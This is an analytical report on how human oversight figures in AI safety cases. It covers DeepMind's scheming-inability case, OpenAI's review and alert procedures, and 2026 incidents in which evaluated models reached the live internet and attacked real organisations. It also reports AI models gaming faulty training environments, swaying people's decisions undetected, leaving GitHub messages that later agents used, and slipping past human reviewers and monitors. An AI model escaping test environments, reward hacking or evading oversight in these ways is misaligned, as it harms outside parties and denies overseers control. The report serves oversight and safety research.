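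A regulator could reasonably read Article 9 as a duty to test oversight with people. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements, which include Article 14 on human oversight. The provider of the credit-scoring system could, for example, mix 50 applications with known scoring errors into an ordinary day's work and count how many the bank's staff correct. If staff corrected 20, they would have missed 60% of the errors, and the provider could change the screen and repeat the test.

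A provider could also argue that Article 9 concerns only the system's own performance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency, and it could settle the question. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If the standard accepts a list of oversight features as sufficient, most providers will have little legal reason to test whether those features help anyone catch an error.

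## What AI safety cases say about people

A developer whose safety case relies on human oversight has to show that the oversight works, whatever the EU AI Act turns out to require. For example, if the case claims that staff will catch a harmful change to the company's code, the developer needs evidence that they will.

### How safety cases came to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. By 2024 a few developers had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and promise precautions for models that have them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a safety case for each system. The developer would write it before a major decision such as a release, an internal or outside reviewer would check it, and a board or regulator would then decide.

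One sketch of a safety case covers an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use. The model's risk of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million a year. An AI assistant would monitor how people used the model and flag suspected violations to "a member of staff". The sketch lists five kinds of evidence, including test results and a report from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, but none concerns the member of staff who would receive the flags.

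The omission matters little in that sketch because its argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if someone tries. But Buhl and colleagues suggested that developers of more dangerous models could instead argue that their safeguards work. Such a case could easily depend on whether the staff member reads the flags and acts on them.

Developers now publish system cards, which describe a model and its tests at release, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Full safety cases are rarer. Senior bodies make or oversee the riskiest decisions. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind uses internal safety councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. These bodies depend on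 what evaluators and engineers tell them, so a weak claim about staff lower in the organization can pass every level of approval.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step argument. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Second, tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

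For the first step, DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. The argument's diagram states the premise about people without qualification: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

If the premise is false, a clumsy model could also cause severe harm, and showing that Gemini lacks top-level stealth would do much less to rule out that harm. Relying on this premise is like the owner of the invented tank deciding how reliable the trip needs to be by assuming that the operator never misses the alarm.

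The case doesn't identify the people who provide this oversight. Barrett and colleagues had to build their own model of the system to examine the case, and two of its eleven components were people: a developer who sets the task and a reviewer who approves the result. They add that someone usually has the authority to block the AI's actions, revoke its access or shut it down. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they call an intuitive analogy.

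### The external review

Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The only close precedent they knew of was the review of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out for itself how severe harm could occur and listed defeaters for each part of the argument. It also wrote three "counter-cases", including one on human oversight, which are structured arguments that the safety case has not established its conclusion.

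The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, so its verdict is unlikely to be balanced. Bloomfield also helped develop Assurance 2.0. Some team members had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the paper doesn't record whether it commented.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

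A single counter-example is enough to refute a premise that something cannot happen, and the team offered two main ones. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system made a change without needing to hide anything, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

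The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. They say CrowdStrike cost Britain alone $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate.

DeepMind could reply that its premise was about deliberate sabotage, while both of these were accidents. Controls that miss an occasional accident might still stop most saboteurs. But this weakens the premise from "cannot" to "usually cannot", so the number of attempts matters. Suppose code review catches 99 out of 100 harmful changes. An employee who tries once has a 1% chance of success. If a model's failed attempts look like ordinary bugs, so nobody shuts it down, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful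 change through in 100 attempts.

### Five grounds against relying on oversight

The counter-case gives five reasons to doubt that human oversight would work as DeepMind assumes:

- The case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene or how they would switch the model off.
- It asserts that ordinary oversight of employees prevents severe harm, but doesn't demonstrate it.
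- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and on a larger scale, can produce more than people can review, may have skills that reviewers don't understand, and can fail in the same way across many copies.
- Oversight will probably be weaker in practice, because it costs time and money and because people check less as they come to trust a system.
- Overseers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. A model may manipulate them, and they may misunderstand what it can access.

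DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these doubts, noting that companies might oversee AI less strictly than they oversee people, especially when a model produces a lot of code, and that a model might act too fast for anyone to stop it. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

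The lack of detail about oversight is the most serious fault, because nobody can test a reviewer if the case doesn't describe the reviewer's job. Anderson found the same fault in chemical companies' safety reports over twenty years ago. The points about weaker oversight and overseers' errors are plausible, but the team had no data on how Google's staff perform.

The team cites one relevant result from DeepMind's own tests: models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. Even the lower figure is more than three times the 0.1 failure probability that process companies usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm. The tests didn't measure Google's real oversight, so the range can't be used as its error rate, but it is a good reason to measure that rate.

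The team also points out that oversight may not stay independent of the models. If AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software that later checks other AI systems, one flaw could affect both the model and the safeguard. A layer of protection analysis would not give such a safeguard full credit.

How much these faults matter depends on what DeepMind used the case for. The model card cites the case, but the review team couldn't tell whether it had supported the decision to deploy Gemini or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, leaving out the reviewers' roles is a much smaller failing.

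### Harm that starts with a staff error

Barrett and colleagues also describe how an employee could cause severe harm by accident while using a model. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings along with the code and writes a plausible summary, and the automated tests pass. A colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Under normal variations in demand, the new settings cause a chain of failures that affects payment companies, airlines and hospitals.

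In another scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds credentials and sends them outside the company. The team published this scenario in April 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

Stealth and awareness would help the model in these scenarios, but neither is necessary, so the harm could happen even if DeepMind's tests are entirely correct. One of the team's recommended changes is to limit DeepMind's claim to scheming. This would exclude such accidents, but DeepMind would then need to cover them elsewhere. The team considers the scenarios moderately plausible without further safeguards, based on internal discussion rather than a count of similar errors.

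It proposes supporting the weak claims about oversight with evidence from operations. Developers should show how well reviewers and monitors perform under realistic conditions, including when a model is trying to deceive them, and that the layers of oversight are independent. They should also give outside reviewers logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that staff applied the controls. HSE's inspectors look for similar evidence when they ask an operator to walk through a critical task.

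### Two proposals from York

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), argues that safety cases for AI should cover more than the model. It criticises work on frontier AI for focusing almost exclusively on dangerous capabilities, without reference to any particular use. A balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) case should weigh safety against values such as fairness, connect technical claims to their social and ethical setting, and build on established practices such as hazard analysis.

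The proposal combines four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system in which the AI works, models built for a single purpose, and general-purpose models. It places human oversight in the argument about the whole system, alongside redundancy and monitoring. This improves on DeepMind's case because oversight becomes a risk control that the developer has to show is suitable, with evidence, instead of a background assumption.

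Habli and colleagues also recognise that an overseer's competence isn't enough. People who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system can't oversee it properly, and no test of the model will reveal that problem. However, their outline sets no success rate for overseers and doesn't explain how to measure one. For the system argument, it refers developers to SACE, an existing set of patterns for autonomous systems.

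*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contends that many existing proposals, which it calls "alignment safety cases", depart from methods established in other safety-critical industries, as the conference version puts it. Its case study covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper mainly challenges how developers have been building their safety cases. The BIG argument is more directly useful for working out where overseers belong in a case.

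### What OpenAI asks of its staff

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

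OpenAI's guidelines give people specific jobs, which are easier to examine than DeepMind's "default oversight". The table draws on press accounts by 卜 (*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*) and The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

| Person | Task | What else could catch a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who check training data | Find faulty tasks that reward a model for cheating | AI agents also check the data |
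| A second team member | Write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately | Senior leaders review the case |
| Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist | Veto the run if the case is inadequate | Each of the others also has a veto |
| On-call responder | Respond to a priority alert before a deadline | The run pauses automatically if nobody responds |
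| Auditors | Verify what the safety case claims | A board committee can also read the case |

Neither account gives any measurement of how well people do these jobs, and 卜 notes that OpenAI is still implementing the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice, but did not know whether it would be enough.

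The dissent report is a good idea, because someone other than the author looks for defeaters. Its value depends on how independent that person is from the training team. The independence of the vetoes is also in question, because the senior leaders who hold them all read the same document and work for the same company.

OpenAI also makes the leader of a training run accountable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and includes safety in performance reviews. This gives managers a reason to take the case seriously, but it could discourage people from reporting their own errors. Barrett and colleagues recommend a no-blame culture and would have the company, not named employees, sign the case.

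Time pressure also affects the people who write these documents. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 essay that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to guard against human error with the kind of redundancy used at nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's account, but Robinson was well placed to see how the reports were written.

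### Answering an alert about a model

The on-call responder's job most closely resembles the tank operator's response to an alarm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule from August 2026 that gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false. If they can't, the process stops. This is safer than at the tank, where the transfer continues if the operator does nothing.

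The automatic stop protects against a responder who is asleep or busy, but not against one who reads a genuine alert and dismisses it as false. OpenAI wants its monitors to miss as little as possible, and monitors set that way usually produce many false alarms. If only one alert in 200 is genuine, a responder who dismisses all of them is right 99.5% of the time. Stopping a training run is also expensive, which gives staff a reason to decide the alert is false.

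Britain's nuclear regulator expects safety systems to act automatically when a fault develops within about half an hour. Half an hour may also be too long. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital would have lost about $300 million in that time.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The 35 seconds may be most of the delay when the monitoring system gives the instruction, but they are only about 2% of it when staff use their full 30 minutes first.

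The September guidelines cover only training. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, so its involvement appears to be optional.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar approach for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well companies can monitor their models. Staff could still dismiss genuine alerts from an excellent monitoring system, so the criteria would also need to cover how staff respond to alerts. The proposal does not specify how the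 criteria would be enforced.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get access to unreleased models, source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for the work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that these assessments complement its safety cases.

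Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. None of these claims is about whether staff would respond correctly to a detection.

Apollo may still learn a lot about that from talking to employees, but the agreement limits what it can publish. It can't use information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. If employees said they cleared alerts without reading them, Apollo would need logs or direct observation to publish that finding without OpenAI's confirmation.

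## Evidence on human error in building and overseeing AI

AI companies publish little about how often their staff make mistakes. Most of what outsiders know comes from a series of incidents in 2026, which the companies described in varying detail, and from one large experiment on people who approve an AI agent's commands.

### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In the usual exercise, the model gets a fictional target on a closed network and has to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied some of the environments. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did, and in a few runs they attacked real organisations.

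Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and reports that neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic lists checks that could have caught the error: testing every route to the internet before the first run, watching the logs in real time, and reading the transcripts (the records of what a model did) more thoroughly afterwards.

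The open connection was a hidden fault, like the blind flange on Piper Alpha. Anthropic found it only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

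The response was quick once someone looked. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that the delay before then was roughly three months, counting from the earliest incident in April, and that it saw no sign the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem. The delay was about twice as long, because Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that were discovered in August while Anthropic was assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

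Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The three incidents from July involved six runs, so a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Even a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed all six.

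### What Irregular's account adds

Irregular described a second error, which affected one of the tests. Its engineers had to invent a company for the model to attack. They normally check that the name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight". The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, though it doesn't blame the error on that pace.

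Irregular's account is thin on exactly the points a human factors analyst would need. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular gives three different explanations for the name: staff missed the domain, the domain was obscure, or someone may have registered it after the check. Irregular plans to repeat the check before each run, and Woodward points out that this directly addresses only the last explanation. (A repeat check might also catch a name that the first one missed, but only if the second person searches differently.)

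The misunderstanding about internet access is just as hard to analyse, because neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's explains who misunderstood what. If Irregular's staff thought Anthropic wanted the connection open, they made a mistake that a shared written specification would have helped prevent. If someone meant to close it and forgot, that was a lapse, and a specification would have made little difference. An automatic test before each run would catch both kinds of error, and Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

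The logs are also hard to review. The attacks on outsiders usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of these intended attacks too. It plans much more manual review, so people will face a long, monotonous search for a rare event among false alarms. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved the problem before it offered its services.

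OpenAI also blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" at Irregular for letting its agents reach the public internet, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. Irregular's spokesperson told The Record that all three developers' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". According to the AI Incident Database entry, Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved or what happened inside the affected company.

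Three competing developers had therefore relied on the same evaluator's setup. If each had claimed in its safety case that its tests were sealed, the same fault would have undermined all three cases.

### Other hidden faults

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Whatever the cause, a filter that isn't running looks the same from outside as one that has nothing to block, so only a deliberate test will reveal the failure, as with the trip on the invented tank.

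Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its training software. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content system left nearly 3,000 of the company's internal files open to the public.

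Anthropic appears often in this record partly because it has published more than most companies about its own faults, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which company makes the most errors.

### Staff who caused harm and staff who dismissed warnings

Errors that cause immediate harm are easier to notice. Five days after the incident with the exposed files, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine update.

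At Meta, an employee followed advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal platform, and for two hours some engineers had access to systems they had no permission to see. *Three massive AI failures in one month expose governance crisis* (2026) relays reporting by The Information, to which Meta confirmed the incident. The incident looks like automation bias, but Meta's internal report also pointed to other, unspecified problems, so the employee's trust in the agent may be only part of the explanation.

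The clearest case of a failed response comes from Anthropic's training. Models train in environments that contain tasks and a way to score the results. If an environment is faulty, the model can learn to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

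Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It doesn't report how many flags they dismissed or how long the environments stayed in use. OpenAI's automatic stop for unanswered alerts wouldn't prevent this kind of error. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. More precise monitors may help more than stricter criteria, because reviewers who see fewer false alarms have less reason to assume a flag is false.

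### How people approve an agent's commands

Many people now oversee AI agents in a small way at work. Claude Code, for example, was designed to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so this figure isn't an error rate. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

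Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether users would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

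The testers made 910 errors in 1,053 opportunities, a true human error probability of 0.86. The usual figure for an alarm response is 0.1. The comparison is a little unfair to the testers, because an alarm sounds only when something seems wrong, whereas a permission request also appears for safe commands and looks the same each time.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a real agent's harmful command may look reasonable in context. Real users could therefore do better or worse than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

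It also supported the change with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

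Users seem to read more carefully when a request contains something to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect taste, since people can dislike a safe plan.

### Switching approval off

Many users stop approving individual commands. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they may be watching and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. These rates don't measure how many harmful actions users catch.

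In its report on these data, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the trend as a steady build-up of trust. It adds that users have to change the default settings to get automatic approval, so some may simply be setting up the product the way they prefer. Users who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected and may have been comfortable with less control from the start.

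By June 2026, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written standing rules to approve certain commands. A safety case that counted user approval of each action as a safeguard would have been wrong for at least a quarter of sessions, even if the remaining users read every request carefully.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default, which follows the hierarchy of controls. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice has some merit, because someone who reviews three important changes a day has a better chance of staying alert than someone who approves a hundred trivial ones. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a company that follows this advice should test its reviewers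 too.

### Whether a person and an AI check better together

A developer could respond to these findings by using both checks, so that the AI and the person each catch what the other misses. Radpour (2026) argues for this approach to laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. He objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. He argues that a model that finds 70% can still be useful if it finds hazards that a tired or distracted researcher overlooks.

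Radpour illustrates the benefit with a table. If a person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. For a tired person on a night shift who misses half, the figure is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. These figures are projected rather than measured. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the errors are independent, an assumption known in THERP as zero dependence.

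It also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, but Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some of theirs. If the person dismisses one in ten and leaves those hazards in place, the pair misses 13% of hazards instead of 6%, because the AI correctly flags 70% and a tenth of those add 7 percentage points. Radpour regards false alarms as mere friction compared with missed hazards, but they also make people more likely to dismiss correct warnings.

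The more modest claim that the pair beats the person alone requires a weaker assumption. The AI misses 30% of hazards, and the person alone misses 20%. If the person heeds every warning, the pair does better as long as the person catches more than a third of the hazards that the AI misses. Radpour assumes 80% in his table. He also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This result was measured, so it doesn't depend on assuming that human and AI errors are independent. But the research compares the pair only with clinicians alone, so it doesn't show whether the pair did better than the AI would have by itself.

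In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so their judgments can be compared directly. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement, and subtracting gives the rest.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

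If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. The pair does better than either alone, as the claim requires, but the person adds only 0.6 percentage points.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, matching their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. They refused only 6, or about 5%, so they were weakest on the commands where a second check was most needed. In THERP's terms, the dependence between the classifier and a tester who checks after it falls between high and complete. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used.

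The testers also didn't know a classifier was involved. People who know a machine has already screened a command will probably check it less carefully, because of the same complacency that contributed to the Tempe crash.

Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. He still expects human and AI errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises, because a language model doesn't get tired or distracted. This suggests that their errors have different causes, but a person and a machine can still be wrong at the same time if the same evidence misleads both.

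In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this explanation mainly on the models' written reasoning. After more tests, it withdrew the explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. When it tried one of its new automated monitors on the most worrying transcript, the monitor also accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, and missed the incident.

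A second check on such a transcript would be more useful if the reviewer saw different evidence, such as the network logs without the model's commentary. The reviewer could then see that packets were going to a real address without relying on the model's account of the situation.

### What nobody has counted

Apart from the permission study, none of this evidence gives an error rate per opportunity. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first count works out to about 1 in 23,500 runs. These figures measure how often a model attacked an outsider, so they are little help in estimating how often people set up a test wrongly. In a hypothetical case where staff prepared 200 environments and left three open to the internet, their error rate would be 1.5%, however few runs ended in an attack.

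The share of training environments that Anthropic flagged, 10%, is closer to a human error rate, because each environment was an opportunity for error. But that figure combines several kinds of fault and omits faults the monitors missed. Estimating an error rate for the reviewers who dismissed correct flags would require Anthropic to publish how many flags they saw, how many were correct and how many of the correct ones they dismissed.

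Near-miss reports are rare. METR (2026) published one about its own security. In March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had inadvertently left exposed. The second attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information. It treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models took unsanctioned actions in its own tests, but it found no resulting harm. The Record contrasts the institute's report, which gave the number of incidents and the times of detection, with Irregular's, which gave neither.

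Companies have reasons not to publish their near misses, and their staff may have reasons not to report them internally. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for an accident-free record can discourage reporting. Anthropic describes its approach to the July incidents as blameless, which should encourage reporting, but outsiders can't tell from published incidents how many smaller ones its staff reported.

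The largest gap is in evidence about professional overseers at work. Anthropic's testers were temporary recruits in a mock project. A safety case depends most on the engineers who review code, the responders who answer alerts and the staff who judge flagged environments. These people know their systems far better than the recruits knew theirs, but they may also be more tired, more trusting of familiar tools and under more pressure to let work continue. The incidents show that they make errors, but not how often.

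METR may supply some of this evidence. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents lasts at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

Companies could also test their overseers directly by slipping known bad cases into the real queue of alerts or code changes, much as Anthropic slipped dangerous commands into its study. They would have to interpret the results carefully, because people may behave differently when they are being assessed. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the same workshop that trainees on an AI-based surgical course were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally. If reviewers expect a missed test case to count against them, they may start flagging everything, and the results would reflect their fear of the test instead of their normal work.

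## A critical task analysis for an AI evaluation, worked through

A laboratory can apply critical task analysis to the job of launching a test, to look for errors in its setup before it has an incident like the one in Irregular's tests.

In an invented example, a laboratory measures how well an AI agent can break into computers on a small closed network. The accident to prevent is an attack on someone outside the laboratory, so the agent must have no internet access. Engineers launch 500 of these tests a year from templates, which are files of saved settings, some supplied by a contractor. Each launch starts many runs.

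The analyst sits beside an engineer during an ordinary launch and writes down the steps:

1. Choose the template.
2. Set the network isolation.
3. Verify that the isolation works.
4. Load the list of permitted targets.
5. Launch the test.
6. Watch for alerts.
7. Stop the run when it finishes or goes wrong.
8. Revoke the credentials (the passwords and keys that the agent used).

Launching takes one click and is hard to get wrong, but it is the last moment at which an earlier error is still harmless, so the analyst looks hardest at the steps before it. Instead of setting the isolation as the written procedure requires, the engineer may copy last week's template and assume that it includes the setting. The setting may also not do what its name suggests. An empty list of permitted websites could block the agent from every site or, because of a bug, let it reach all of them.

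### Errors and better controls

For five of the steps, the analysis might look like this.

| Step | Possible error | Consequence | What makes it more likely | Existing control | Better control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the template | Engineer picks one meant for tests that need the internet | Every run starts with an open connection | Forty templates with similar names | Engineer reads the name | Separate systems for the two kinds of test, so the wrong template won't load |
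| Set the isolation | Engineer skips it, thinking the contractor has done it | Every run starts with an open connection | Vague handover note from the contractor | Written procedure | Isolation stays on unless someone with authority turns it off |
| Verify the isolation | Engineer ticks the box without testing | The earlier error stays hidden | Deadline | Signed checklist | Software tries to reach the internet before each launch and blocks the launch if it succeeds |
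| Watch for alerts | Responder dismisses a genuine alert | The agent carries on | Night-time alerts, most of them false | A second responder on call | Software stops the run first and then alerts the responder |
| Revoke the credentials | Engineer forgets | A later agent or an outsider can use them | The next launch is waiting | Weekly review | Credentials expire when the run ends |

The second row resembles what happened at Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since said the tests ran without the isolation controls configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

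The last row also has a precedent. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Stopping a run doesn't remove what the agent leaves behind, so the laboratory needs a step for finding and closing any outside accounts.

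Loading the targets can go wrong in a way that a network engineer might not think of. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents broke them even with correct instructions. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

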